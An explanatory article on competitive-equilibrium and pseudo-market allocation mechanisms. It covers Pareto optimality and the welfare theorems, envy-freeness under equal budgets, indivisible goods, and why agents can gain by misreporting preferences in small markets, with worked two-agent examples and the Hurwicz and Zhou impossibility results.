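# Competitive-equilibrium allocation mechanisms: Pareto optimality, incentives in large markets, scarcity and need

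## How a market can be used to allocate goods

A competitive-equilibrium allocation mechanism uses prices to divide scarce goods among people. People report what they want, a central body calculates prices at which total purchases fit the supply, and each person receives the best selection of goods their budget covers at those prices. The budget is often artificial money with no use outside the procedure, so the method suits goods that an institution does not want to sell for cash, such as dormitory rooms, university course places or donated food. The idea comes from general equilibrium theory, the part of economics that studies how prices balance many markets at once. It belongs equally to mechanism design, which studies rules for reaching good outcomes when participants know things that the rule-maker does not.

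### Agents, bundles and prices

Economists call the participants agents. An agent may be a person, a household or an organisation. A bundle lists the quantity of each good, so with two goods, (0.75, 0.25) means three quarters of a unit of the first and a quarter of a unit of the second. An agent's preferences are its ranking of all possible bundles, and a utility function represents that ranking by assigning higher numbers to bundles the agent likes better. These numbers only compare bundles for a single agent. Multiplying all of an agent's numbers by ten does not change its choices, so a high number is not evidence that the agent gains more from a good than another agent would.

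Each good has a price per unit, and each agent has a budget. An agent's demand is the bundle it ranks highest among those it can afford at the given prices. The market clears when total demand for each good is no more than its supply and every good with some left over has a price of zero. A competitive equilibrium consists of prices and an allocation (a list of who gets which bundle) such that every agent gets the bundle it demands and the market clears.

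An allocation mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports of their preferences into an allocation. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, 2022) describes the basic competitive-equilibrium version, in which each agent reports its utility function to a centre, the centre computes an equilibrium for the reported functions, and each agent receives its bundle from that equilibrium. Agents do not bid, and the centre need not announce prices, because it selects each agent's bundle itself. Since the centre knows an agent's preferences only from its report, an agent that misreports receives the best bundle for the preferences it reported, at prices that its false report helped to set.

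### Three settings

The same notion of equilibrium fits three situations, which differ mainly in where the budgets come from.

In an exchange economy, the agents own the goods at the start. An agent's budget is the value of its holdings at current prices, so a change in prices changes budgets as well as costs.

In a Fisher market, a centre owns the goods and each agent has a fixed budget. The model is named after the economist Irving Fisher, whose 1891 doctoral thesis at Yale included a hydraulic apparatus for calculating equilibrium prices, as Brainard and Scarf recount in *How to Compute Equilibrium Prices in 1891*. Today a computer can find the equilibrium by solving an optimisation problem called the Eisenberg–Gale program. For a wide class of utility functions, the equilibrium allocation maximises the sum of the logarithms of the agents' utilities, weighted by their budgets. The textbook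 *AI, Games, and Markets* proves this for utilities that are linear in quantities and shows that the same calculation gives the prices. The price of a good is the rate at which the maximum would rise if there were slightly more of it.

A pseudo-market is a market in which agents hold budgets of tokens, artificial money that they can spend only inside the mechanism. *Constrained Pseudo-market Equilibrium* (2019) calls these tokens "funny money". Hylland and Zeckhauser first proposed pseudo-markets in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (1979), for cases where real money is unacceptable. They remark that few university faculties would let their wealthier members buy their way out of committee work.

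Their goods were also indivisible, so a market-clearing price may not exist. Suppose two students, each with a budget of 1, want the same room. At any price up to 1 both demand it, and at any higher price neither can afford it. *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets* (2019) develops one remedy, making the budgets slightly unequal, but with several goods even this does not always produce an equilibrium. Hylland and Zeckhauser instead sell chances of getting a good. If the whole room costs 2, each student's budget buys a one-half probability of getting it, and the market clears.

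In their full procedure, the centre assigns each person a budget, and each person reports a utility number for every position. The numbers must show strength of preference as well as order, because people will be choosing among lotteries and will rank them by expected utility (the average of the numbers, weighted by the probabilities). The centre then simulates the market. It buys each person the best affordable set of probability shares adding up to exactly one, choosing the cheapest if several are equally good. Finally, it holds a lottery that gives each person one position, with the probabilities it bought for them.

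Hylland and Zeckhauser work through an example with 21 people and three positions, here labelled P, Q and R, with seven places each. Everyone has a budget of 1, and the clearing prices are 10/7 for P, 8/7 for Q and 0 for R. Ten people buy a 7/10 chance of P and a 3/10 chance of R. Eight buy a 7/8 chance of Q and a 1/8 chance of R. The remaining three like R best and get it for certain. The chances add up to seven for each position. One of the eight buyers of Q likes P best, with utilities of 100 for P, 86 for Q and 0 for R. This person still chooses Q because, at its lower price, the budget buys a 7/8 chance, worth 75.25, whereas it would buy only a 7/10 chance of P, worth 70.

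If the closing lottery drew separately for each person, it could assign nine people to seven places. Hylland and Zeckhauser avoid this by shifting probability around closed loops in the table of shares. Each shift keeps every row and column total fixed and turns at least one entry into zero. The shifts continue until the table holds only zeros and ones.

Finding the prices is harder. Raising the price of an over-demanded position can increase demand for it, so adjusting prices step by step may never reach an equilibrium. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (2026) describes computational difficulty as perhaps the main reason institutions have not adopted pseudo-markets more widely. Even very small markets can be difficult. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) cites one with five agents, five goods and utilities of only 0, 1/2 and 1,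 in which every exact equilibrium includes an irrational price.

It also matters that the agents hold tokens and not shares of the goods, because an economy in which they trade shares can lack an equilibrium where the token version has one. Hylland and Zeckhauser give an example with one place in P, two places in Q and three people, of whom the first two prefer P and the third prefers Q. With budgets of 1 each, a price of 2 for P and 0 for Q clears the market: the first two people each get an even chance of P or Q, and the third gets Q for certain. Suppose instead that each person starts with an equal share of the places, a 1/3 chance of P and a 2/3 chance of Q. If P costs more than Q, the first two can afford no more of P than the third they already own, and the third person wants none, so a third of the place in P goes unsold at a positive price. If P costs no more than Q, the first two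 each demand the whole place in P, so no prices clear the market.

### Standards for judging an allocation

An allocation is Pareto optimal if no feasible allocation makes some agent better off and none worse off. This standard can be harder to meet than it may appear when goods are allocated by lottery. In another of Hylland and Zeckhauser's examples, three people compete for single places in P, Q and R. Two of them have utilities of 100, 10 and 0, and the third has 100, 80 and 0. If they choose in random order, each has a one-third chance of every position, which gives the first two an expected utility of about 36.7 and the third 60. All three would do better if the third person took Q and the other two tossed a coin for P, which would raise their expected utilities to 50, 50 and 80. If each person has a budget of 1, prices of 2, 1 and 0 lead to that assignment. Random order does worse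 because it uses only people's rankings, which are the same for all three.

A mechanism is strategy-proof if truthful reporting is best for every agent, in a market of any size, whatever the others report. Many commonly used rules fail this test. In 1977 Harvard College began to fill its student houses by considering everyone's first choices before anyone's second, and a student whose favourite house was popular could gain by listing a less popular one first. Hylland and Zeckhauser report that administrators believed many students did so. Competitive-equilibrium mechanisms are not strategy-proof either, but their defenders argue that this matters less in large markets. A price taker, an agent who treats prices as unaffected by its own report, has nothing to gain from a false report, because the centre will already buy it the best bundle available at those prices. This suggests a weaker property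 called incentive compatibility in the large, which means that the gain from misreporting shrinks to zero as the market grows.

An allocation is envy-free if no agent prefers another agent's bundle to its own. A competitive equilibrium is envy-free when all agents have the same token budget. Because they also face the same prices, each agent can afford any other agent's bundle. In equilibrium, each agent holds the bundle it likes best among those it can afford, so it likes its own at least as much as any other agent's. This is called an equal-budget equilibrium here, and competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI) in the literature.

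The argument does not depend on the shape of the agents' preferences. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) accordingly finds that envy-freeness still holds in pseudo-markets where people do not rank lotteries by expected utility, but that efficiency does not automatically carry over. Equal budgets also ensure that no agent does worse than under an equal split. At equilibrium prices, the whole supply costs what the agents spend in total, which is at most one token each. With n agents, a bundle containing 1/n of everything therefore costs at most one token, so every agent could have chosen it. Peysakhovich and colleagues note that a scaled version of envy-freeness holds when budgets differ. For example, an agent with half of another's budget does not prefer half of the other's bundle to its own.

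An allocation can be free of envy and still give some people better outcomes than others. In the 21-person case, three people were certain to get their favourite position, while nobody else had more than a 7/8 chance of any position they paid for. Hylland and Zeckhauser see nothing unfair in this, because those three wanted positions that few others did.

### An example with two agents

In a small example, agents A and B share one unit of each of two divisible goods, x and y, and each agent has a token budget of 1. Agent A's utility is x^0.75 · y^0.25 and agent B's is x^0.25 · y^0.75. Agent A cares more about x and agent B more about y, but both want some of each because a bundle that lacks either good has zero utility.

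Utility functions of this form, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, make demand easy to work out. At an agent's best bundle, a little more spending on x adds as much utility as a little more spending on y. For agent A, 0.75 divided by its spending on x therefore equals 0.25 divided by its spending on y, so it spends 0.75 tokens on x and 0.25 on y, whatever the prices. Agent B spends 0.25 tokens on x and 0.75 on y.

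If p is the price of x, agent A buys 0.75/p units and agent B buys 0.25/p, for a total of 1/p. Only one unit exists, so p must be 1. At a price of 0.8, for example, the two agents would ask for 1.25 units. The same calculation gives a price of 1 for y, and the equilibrium under truthful reports is as follows.

| | Bundle (x, y) | Utility of own bundle | Utility of the other's bundle | Utility of an equal split |
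|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.570 | 0.329 | 0.500 |
| Agent B | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.570 | 0.329 | 0.500 |

Neither agent envies the other, and both do better than they would with half of each good. The allocation also solves the Eisenberg–Gale program, which maximises the product of the two utilities when budgets are equal. That product is about 0.325 here, compared with 0.25 under the equal split. But each agent accounts for half of all spending, so neither has much reason to act as a price taker.

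### Four claims

Devanur, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *A New Class of Combinatorial Markets with Covering Constraints*, bring together several of the advantages that economists and computer scientists see in equilibrium prices: Pareto optimality, the prevention of artificial scarcity, and honest reporting where no single agent is large enough to affect prices significantly. A further claim concerns need, which Hylland and Zeckhauser already saw in 1979 as a growing reason for allocating goods outside ordinary markets. Stated separately, the claims are these:

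1. The allocation is Pareto optimal.
2. Truthful reporting is safe when the market is large, whereas in a small market an agent can sometimes gain by misreporting.
3. The mechanism prevents artificial scarcity, in which people go without goods that they want although the supply exists.
4. The mechanism favours those with the greatest need. This may refer to absolute need, how much an agent would benefit compared with other agents, or to relative need, how much it values one good compared with another.

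## When a competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal

According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal if a few conditions hold. The conditions are mild when people divide goods they always want more of. They can fail when each person gets a single room or job, so a mechanism for such cases needs an extra rule to ensure optimality.

### The first welfare theorem

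The proof works by comparing costs. In equilibrium, each agent holds the best bundle within its budget, so it could not afford a better one. If a reallocation helped someone and hurt nobody, the new bundles would together cost more than the entire supply is worth, which is impossible because they are a division of that supply.

Let p be the equilibrium prices, S the supply and x_i agent i's equilibrium bundle. That bundle costs p·x_i, the sum over all goods of price times quantity. Suppose that another feasible allocation gives each agent i a bundle y_i that it likes at least as much as x_i, and that at least one agent strictly prefers its new bundle.

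1. If agent i prefers y_i to x_i, then p·y_i is greater than p·x_i. Otherwise the agent could have afforded y_i and would have chosen it. This assumes that agents are price takers, that every good has a price, and that there are no externalities (effects of one agent's bundle on another agent's well-being).
2. If agent i likes y_i exactly as much as x_i, then p·y_i is at least p·x_i. Otherwise the agent could afford y_i with tokens to spare, and could spend them on a bundle close to y_i that it likes better than both. This assumes local non-satiation, which means that every bundle has another one arbitrarily close to it that the agent prefers.
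3. Adding up over all agents, the bundles y_i cost more in total than the bundles x_i.
4. The bundles x_i cost exactly p·S in total, because any good with some left over has a price of zero.
5. The bundles y_i use no more of any good than the supply contains, so they cost at most p·S in total. But they also cost more than the bundles x_i, which cost p·S. This is a contradiction, so no such allocation exists.

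In the earlier example with agents A and B, both prices are 1, each agent spends one token, and the supply is worth two tokens. At those prices, neither agent can reach a utility above 0.570 without spending more than one token. An allocation that raised one agent's utility above 0.570 and kept the other's at 0.570 would therefore cost more than two tokens.

Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, proves the theorem in this way for economies that also produce goods. The proof takes an equilibrium as given instead of showing that one exists, so it doesn't require agents to prefer mixed bundles to extreme ones. It requires a finite number of people and goods. Hammond notes that the theorem can fail in models with an endless succession of generations, where both numbers are infinite.

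Each assumption about choice rules out a problem. If a college prices its rooms but assigns parking spaces by lottery, a student without a car may hold a space that a driver would gladly give up a better room to get. If students care who lives next door, moving other students can make them better off even when their own rooms stay the same. Price-taking is less of a problem here than in an ordinary market, because the centre buys each bundle at the final prices and never holds back demand to lower them.

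An equilibrium can still be optimal when there are externalities, since a mechanism can sometimes price them. *Constrained Pseudo-market Equilibrium* applies this idea to students choosing roommates. If Alice buys a one-half chance of living with Bob, Bob must accept a one-half chance of living with Alice, and the prices make her pay for the effect on him. The same method can ensure that each region gets a minimum number of doctors by charging more for posts in popular hospitals. The outcome is optimal among the assignments that satisfy the constraints.

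Hammond also distinguishes Pareto optimality from weak Pareto optimality, which requires only that no feasible allocation makes every agent better off at once. To prove that a competitive equilibrium is weakly Pareto optimal, it is enough that any bundle an agent prefers costs more than the agent's current one, so local non-satiation is unnecessary. But Echenique, Miralles and Zhang (2020) point out in *Fairness and Efficiency for Allocations with Participation Constraints* that an allocation is weakly optimal whenever one agent cannot become any better off, even if resources that could help others go unused.

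### Agents who cannot do better

Local non-satiation fails in many pseudo-markets. If each person gets exactly one room, someone who is certain to get their favourite has nothing more to buy. Economists call such a person satiated, and an equilibrium with satiated people may not be Pareto optimal.

Suppose two agents compete for two objects, a and b. Each agent has a budget of 1, and the prices are 2 for a and 0 for b. Agent 2 prefers a, so it buys a one-half chance of a and takes b otherwise. Agent 1 likes the two objects equally, so every lottery it can afford is a best choice, and it may also take a one-half chance of each. Demand then equals supply for both objects, and the market is in equilibrium. This equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, because agent 2 would gain from getting a for certain and agent 1 would lose nothing by taking b.

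The proof fails here because agent 1's new bundle is as good as its old one but costs less. Giving *a* to agent 2 raises the cost of that agent's bundle from 1 to 2 and lowers the cost of agent 1's from 1 to 0. The total cost remains 2, equal to the value of the supply, so there is no contradiction. Miralles and Pycia (2021), in *Foundations of pseudomarkets*, describe a similar case with three agents.

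Hylland and Zeckhauser fix this by requiring the centre to buy the cheapest of a person's best affordable bundles. Agent 1 then gets b for free. If a costs 2, agent 2 can still afford only half of it, so the other half goes unsold and the market no longer clears. If a costs 1, agent 2 can afford it for certain, and the market clears at the optimal allocation.

The equilibrium is Pareto optimal in general if the centre buys each agent the cheapest of their most-preferred affordable bundles. Every equally good bundle then costs at least as much as the agent's own, so the proof no longer depends on local non-satiation. The rule leaves a satiated person no worse off and may help others. Hylland and Zeckhauser explain that a person who is indifferent between two lotteries helps others by leaving them the more valuable one.

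Miralles and Pycia extend the theorem to people who want several items, in any combination. They also show that the rule matters only for people with ties at the top of their rankings. Someone with a single favourite bundle already chooses the cheapest of the best lotteries they can afford. If they are certain to get that bundle, no other lottery is as good. If they are not certain to get it and a cheaper lottery were just as good, they could spend the savings on a larger chance of the favourite and end up better off, so their original choice would not have been the best they could afford.

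### Optimality before and after a lottery

When a mechanism sells chances of getting positions, we can judge the result before or after the lotteries are drawn. An allocation of lotteries is Pareto optimal ex ante if no other feasible allocation of lotteries would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The final assignment is Pareto optimal ex post if no rearrangement of the positions would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

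If the lotteries are Pareto optimal ex ante, every assignment the draw can produce is Pareto optimal ex post. Hylland and Zeckhauser prove this by supposing that the draw could produce an assignment that can be improved, such as one in which two people each hold the position the other prefers. Before the draw, the centre could have slightly lowered each person's chance of their position in that assignment and raised their chance of their position in the improved one by the same amount. Both assignments fill the same places, so the totals for each position would not change. Someone's expected utility would rise and nobody's would fall, so the original lotteries were not optimal ex ante.

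Lotteries that are not optimal ex ante can still produce assignments that are optimal ex post. When the three people in the earlier example choose in random order, every final assignment is optimal ex post because all three rank the positions alike, but their lotteries are not optimal ex ante. Budish, Che and colleagues (2013) describe the same weakness in school admissions, where districts use random priorities to break ties between pupils. The resulting placements are often optimal ex post, even though other lotteries could have given every pupil better prospects.

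A pseudo-market equilibrium under the cheapest-bundle rule is Pareto optimal ex ante and therefore also ex post. It is envy-free ex ante, but may not be ex post. If two students each buy a one-half chance of the same room, neither envies the other before the draw, but the loser envies the winner afterward.

### Indivisible goods and approximate equilibrium

The welfare theorem applies only if an equilibrium exists. Hylland and Zeckhauser prove that one always exists with lotteries over single positions. They use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that a system of interdependent choices has a consistent solution. They consider only prices at which at least one position is free, so that a person who runs out of tokens can make up the remaining probability with that position.

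Many institutions must allocate whole items, often several to each person. An equal-budget equilibrium may then not exist, as in the earlier case of two students who want the same room. *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2010) gives the example of two agents dividing two diamonds and two rocks. Suppose they have identical preferences and each may take two objects. Both prefer the large diamond with the ugly rock to the small diamond with the pretty rock. Because their budgets are also equal, they demand the same objects at any prices, and the market cannot clear.

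A small difference in budgets solves the problem. Let the budgets be 1.1 and 1, and the prices 1.1 for the large diamond, 0.8 for the small one, 0.2 for the pretty rock and 0 for the ugly rock. The richer agent buys the large diamond and takes the ugly rock. The poorer agent cannot afford the large diamond, so it buys the small diamond and the pretty rock for exactly 1. This allocates every object, and the result is Pareto optimal.

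Unequal budgets do not always guarantee an exact equilibrium. In an early draft, Budish (2008) names indivisible goods and complementarities as two obstacles. Complementarities arise when a person wants certain goods only in combination. A tiny change in price can then make someone drop a whole schedule of courses and choose another, so that demand jumps past supply without equaling it.

In the published version, Budish (2011) therefore relaxes two requirements. Budgets may differ, though by as little as the designer likes, and demand need only come close to supply. *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, Chinco's (2011) slides on Budish's paper, gives the formal definition. Each student gets the best affordable schedule, budgets lie between 1 and 1 + β, and the clearing error is at most α. This error is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between demand and supply for each course.

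Budish proves that for any β above zero there is an approximate equilibrium with an error of at most √(σM)/2, where M is the number of courses and σ is the smaller of M and twice the largest number of courses a student may take. With 50 courses and at most five per student, the limit is about 11.2. A gap of one seat in every course would give an error of about 7.1, which is within the limit, but a gap of two seats in each would exceed it. The limit does not depend on the number of students or seats, so in a large university the error is small relative to total enrolment.

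Much of the welfare theorem still holds under this approximation. If we count only the seats that students receive as supply, the market clears exactly. Then, as long as no student is indifferent between two schedules, no exchange of those seats can help one student without hurting another. An empty seat in a course with a positive price may still be wasted, because a student who wants it may be unable to afford it.

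Finding such an allocation can be difficult. Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2013), in *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium*, show that the problem is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest in a class of problems that always have a solution but no known method that is generally fast at finding one.

Lotteries are another way to handle bundles. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives* (2025) proposes a mechanism that gives people random token budgets and uses a single set of prices for both the lotteries and the final allocation. The lotteries are ordinally efficient, a form of ex ante optimality based only on people's rankings. The final allocation is approximately Pareto optimal, even when people want complicated combinations of goods.

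### From an optimal allocation to prices

The second welfare theorem is the converse, and it requires stronger conditions. Under those conditions, any Pareto optimal allocation is a competitive equilibrium at some prices and budgets. A central body that wants a different optimal outcome can therefore change the budgets and leave the allocation to the market.

The main extra condition is that preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. Because the allocation is already optimal, the available supply is not among the total quantities of goods that would be enough to make all agents better off. With convex preferences, these totals form a set without dents, so a flat surface can separate them from the available supply, and the slope of that surface gives the prices. Each agent's budget is then the cost of its bundle at those prices.

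*Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (Hammond, 2004) notes that the main exceptions are extreme allocations, in which some agents are so well off that they could not benefit even from being given everything the others consume. The budgets also do not guarantee the intended result, because they may permit several equilibria.

The budgets of agents A and B determine which optimal allocation they reach in equilibrium. A still spends three quarters of its budget on x, and B spends three quarters of its budget on y. The table gives the equilibrium for three ways of dividing two tokens between them.

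| Budgets (A, B) | Prices (x, y) | A's bundle | B's bundle | Utilities (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.570, 0.570 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 1.25, 0.75 | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.777, 0.334 |
| 2, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1, 0 |

*Competitive Equilibria with Unequal Budgets* (Andelman, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of the theorem for divisible goods and token budgets. It assumes that every agent values every good positively and that an agent's total value is the sum of its values for the goods it holds. The proof also shows how to calculate the prices. It first rearranges shared goods, without changing anyone's utility, until the links between agents and the goods they hold form no closed loops. Within each connected group, it sets prices so that every agent gets the same value per token from each good it holds. It then scales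 each group's prices relative to the others until no agent wants to buy from a different group.

For lotteries over indivisible goods, Miralles and Pycia prove that suitable budgets and prices can support every ex ante optimal assignment in which each person gets one item. Satiation makes this hard to prove, because the standard method of finding prices may give the wrong ones. In their example, there are three places in K and one each in L and M. Two people have utilities of 1/2, 0 and 1 for K, L and M, and the other two have 0, 1 and 1/2. One optimal allocation gives the first pair even chances of K and M, and the second pair even chances of K and L. The standard method may assign a positive price only to M. Both people in the second pair would then choose L for certain, since it is free, but L has only one place. Prices of 0 for K and 2 each for L and M, with budgets of 1, support the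 allocation.

Their result needs a stronger form of optimality when people want bundles. Suppose two students must each take two of four courses, numbered 1 to 4, with one seat in each. The first student gets a utility of 1 from courses 1 and 2 or from 3 and 4, and the second gets 1 from courses 1 and 4 or from 2 and 3. Both get 0.9 from courses 1 and 3 or from 2 and 4, and nothing from any other pair. If they toss a coin for the two pairs worth 0.9, the allocation is Pareto optimal, because whenever one student gets 1, the other gets 0.

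No prices support this allocation. The coin toss gives the first student an average of half a seat in every course. The student would prefer an even chance of getting either courses 1 and 2 or courses 3 and 4, which gives the same average and so costs the same at any prices. The second student can likewise afford a better lottery. Together, the two preferred lotteries would use exactly one seat per course on average, but they cannot both be carried out, because any favourite pair of one student overlaps with any favourite pair of the other. Miralles and Pycia's theorem therefore covers only allocations that remain optimal when compared with every alternative that is feasible on average. Under the cheapest-bundle rule, every equilibrium meets this stricter standard, provided that any good left over has a price of zero.

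### Optimality, fairness and true preferences

Different budgets lead to different optimal allocations, so Pareto optimality alone does little to settle who should get what. If agent A receives the entire supply, the allocation is Pareto optimal, because any gain for B would come at A's expense. Budgets of 1.5 and 0.5 also lead to an optimal allocation, but B's utility is 0.334, lower than the 0.5 it would get from an equal split, even though the equal split is not optimal. Hammond observes that even slavery and starvation can be compatible with Pareto optimality, if they cannot be relieved without making someone else worse off.

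Equal budgets exclude such extremes, but *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) finds that equal-budget allocations do not always maximise total welfare, a standard that compares how much different people gain. An institution can favour some people by giving them larger budgets, though it must then decide whose claims are stronger.

Pareto optimality also takes people's preferences as the measure of what is good for them. Hammond points out that this is an ethical judgement, and that governments reject it when they restrict narcotic drugs or make schooling compulsory.

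The centre can secure optimality only for the preferences people report, whereas Hylland and Zeckhauser define efficiency by people's true utilities. Some reports will be inaccurate because people do not take the time to work out detailed numbers. Hylland and Zeckhauser expect this to do little harm, since people who take little care over a comparison probably do not mind much how it comes out. Deliberate misreporting is more serious, because it can lead the centre to choose one allocation when another would make everyone better off.

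## Why misreporting can pay in a small market

In a market with few agents, each report moves the prices, so an agent can sometimes lower the price of goods it wants by misstating its preferences. In the earlier example, agents A and B have one token each and true utilities of x^0.75 · y^0.25 and x^0.25 · y^0.75, and truthful reports give each a utility of 0.570. If A reports a weight of 0.583 on x instead of 0.75, the price of x falls and A's utility rises to 0.592.

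### The best misreport

Suppose B reports truthfully and A reports a weight of a on x and 1 − a on y. The centre then spends a tokens of A's budget and 0.25 of B's on x, so the price of x is a + 0.25. Likewise, the price of y is 1.75 − a. A receives a/(a + 0.25) units of x and (1 − a)/(1.75 − a) units of y.

A wants the report that maximises its true utility, or equivalently 0.75 times the logarithm of its x plus 0.25 times the logarithm of its y. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

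a(a + 0.25) = (1 − a)(1.75 − a).

The squared terms cancel, leaving 3a = 1.75, so the best report is 7/12, or about 0.583. The prices are then 5/6 for x and 7/6 for y, and A gets the bundle (0.70, 0.357). A's utility is 3.8 percent higher than under a truthful report, while B's falls by 6.8 percent to 0.531. A could not do better by reporting a utility function of another form. B spends a quarter of a token on x and three quarters on y whatever A reports, so each price of x leaves only one possible bundle for A, and varying a from 0 to 1 produces every such bundle.

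A small misreport benefits A by lowering the price of x, the good A buys more of. If A reports 0.74, the prices of x and y become 0.99 and 1.01. The bundle A would have received by telling the truth contains three times as much x as y, so it now costs 0.995 tokens instead of 1. The centre also spends A's tokens in slightly the wrong proportions, but this barely reduces A's utility because the resulting bundle is close to the best one A's tokens could buy.

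Any reported weight between about 0.41 and 0.75 leaves A better off than the truth, so A does not have to find the exact optimum. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) show in *Incentive ratio* that, in nearly the same market, an agent gains even by claiming to want both goods equally, which would give A a utility of 0.587. But A does need to know whether to overstate or understate its weight, because it gains by making its preferences look more like B's. If B also had a weight of 0.75 on x, A could do no better than tell the truth, and if B's weight were 0.9, A would do best to overstate its own weight as about 0.817.

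B can misreport too. In the last row of the table, each agent's report is the best reply to the other's, and both end up worse off than if both had been truthful.

| Reported weights on x (A, B) | Prices (x, y) | A's bundle | B's bundle | True utilities (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | 1, 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.570, 0.570 |
| 0.583, 0.25 | 0.833, 1.167 | (0.70, 0.357) | (0.30, 0.643) | 0.592, 0.531 |
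| 0.634, 0.366 | 1, 1 | (0.634, 0.366) | (0.366, 0.634) | 0.553, 0.553 |

### The loss of Pareto optimality

When only A misreports, the allocation is no longer Pareto optimal for the agents' true preferences. An agent's marginal rate of substitution is the amount of y it would give up per unit of x to get slightly more x. With the utility functions used here, A's rate is 3y/x, or about 1.53, and B's is y/(3x), or about 0.71, where x and y are the amounts each agent holds. Since A's rate is higher, both would gain if A traded some of its y for some of B's x. If they exchanged 0.05 units of each, A's utility would rise from 0.592 to 0.600 and B's from 0.531 to 0.537.

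The centre cannot detect this. Under the preferences A reported, A's rate of substitution is 0.71, equal to B's and to the price ratio. By the first welfare theorem, the allocation is Pareto optimal for the reported preferences.

Like any truthful agent, B is still guaranteed at least an equal split, whatever the others report. In *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018) make a similar point about exchange economies, where an agent that reports its demand honestly is sure to do at least as well as it would by keeping the goods it started with.

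### Hurwicz's theorem

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that, under quite ordinary conditions, no mechanism can be as efficient as the competitive-equilibrium mechanism and also give nobody a reason to misreport. Postlewaite and Schmeidler trace his work on mechanisms to the debate over socialism, in which economists disagreed about whether a central planner could gather information scattered among many people and use it to reach Pareto optimal outcomes.

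Hurwicz's theorem states that in an exchange economy with two agents and two goods, no mechanism can be strategy-proof, Pareto optimal and individually rational at once. A mechanism is individually rational if no agent ends up worse off than with its initial holdings. The theorem applies to mechanisms that must handle a sufficiently wide class of "classical" preferences, as Serizawa (2002) notes in *Inefficiency of strategy-proof rules for pure exchange economies*. An agent with classical preferences prefers more to less and mixtures to extremes, and its ranking has no sudden jumps.

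Suppose two agents, A and B, each start with half of each good, and a mechanism always gives a Pareto optimal and individually rational result.

1. If both agents report truthfully, at least one gets a utility of no more than 0.5699. Otherwise both would do better than in the competitive equilibrium, which is impossible because that equilibrium is optimal. Say this agent is A. If it is B, the same argument works with the goods exchanged.
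2. Now let A claim to want both goods equally. By its reported preferences, the value of a bundle is the square root of x times y, and its initial holdings are worth 0.5. To be individually rational, the mechanism must give A a bundle for which x times y is at least 0.25.
3. The result must also be optimal for the reported preferences, so the two agents' rates of substitution must be equal. This means that A's bundle satisfies y = x/(3 − 2x).
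4. A bundle that meets both conditions contains at least 0.651 units of x and 0.384 units of y. Its true utility to A is at least 0.5707, so A gains by misreporting.

A gains by claiming to prefer what it already has to the bundle it would get by telling the truth, because the mechanism then has to offer it something better. The same argument applies to equal-budget equilibrium, which guarantees everyone at least an equal split, as if each person had started with an equal share.

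A more elaborate procedure, with bids or several rounds of messages, does not avoid the theorem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains why using the revelation principle. If each agent in a procedure has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, a centre could ask the agents for their preferences and carry out those strategies for them. Truthful reporting would then be best for each agent, and the outcome would be the same. So if no strategy-proof mechanism can reach an outcome, no other procedure of this kind can either. The principle also helps to extend Hurwicz's result to a weaker standard, which requires truthful reporting to be best only on average, given what an agent believes about the others.

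### Truthful mechanisms and dictatorship

Hurwicz's theorem does not cover mechanisms that can leave agents worse off than they started. Zhou (1990), in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies*, proves that any strategy-proof and Pareto optimal mechanism for two agents with classical preferences is dictatorial, whatever the number of goods, meaning that the same agent always receives the entire supply. This is Pareto optimal, and it is strategy-proof because the reports don't affect the allocation.

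Momi (2017), in *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods*, describes the method behind several proofs of this kind. An agent's option set contains all the bundles it could get by changing its report while the other reports stay fixed. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, agent A always gets its favourite bundle in its option set, so its indifference curve, which joins bundles it likes equally, touches the edge of the set at that point. If the allocation is optimal, A's curve must also touch one of agent B's indifference curves there. Since this holds for every preference A might report, the edge of A's option set follows a single indifference curve of B's, so A's report cannot affect B's utility. For the same reason, B's report cannot affect A's utility.

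If the agents have utility functions like those of A and B, the mechanism must then be a dictatorship. When both report the same weight w, an optimal allocation gives A some fraction t(w) of both goods and B the rest, so their utilities are t(w) and 1 − t(w). Because neither report affects the other agent's utility, A's utility is t(a) whenever its weight is a, and B's is 1 − t(b) whenever its weight is b. If a and b differ, both agents could gain by trading from any proportional split, so their utilities in an optimal allocation add up to more than 1, unless one of them has everything. Outside that case, t(a) must be greater than t(b), but if the agents exchange weights, t(b) must also be greater than t(a), which is a contradiction. One agent must therefore get everything, and it must be the same agent for every pair of weights.

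Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2014), in *Strategy proofness and Pareto efficiency in quasilinear exchange economies*, credit Hashimoto with proving the result for Cobb–Douglas preferences in 2008, and list similar results for other narrow classes. Leontief preferences, where agents want goods only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, are an exception. Nicolò showed in 2004 that letting agents with these preferences trade at prices fixed in advance is both strategy-proof and Pareto optimal.

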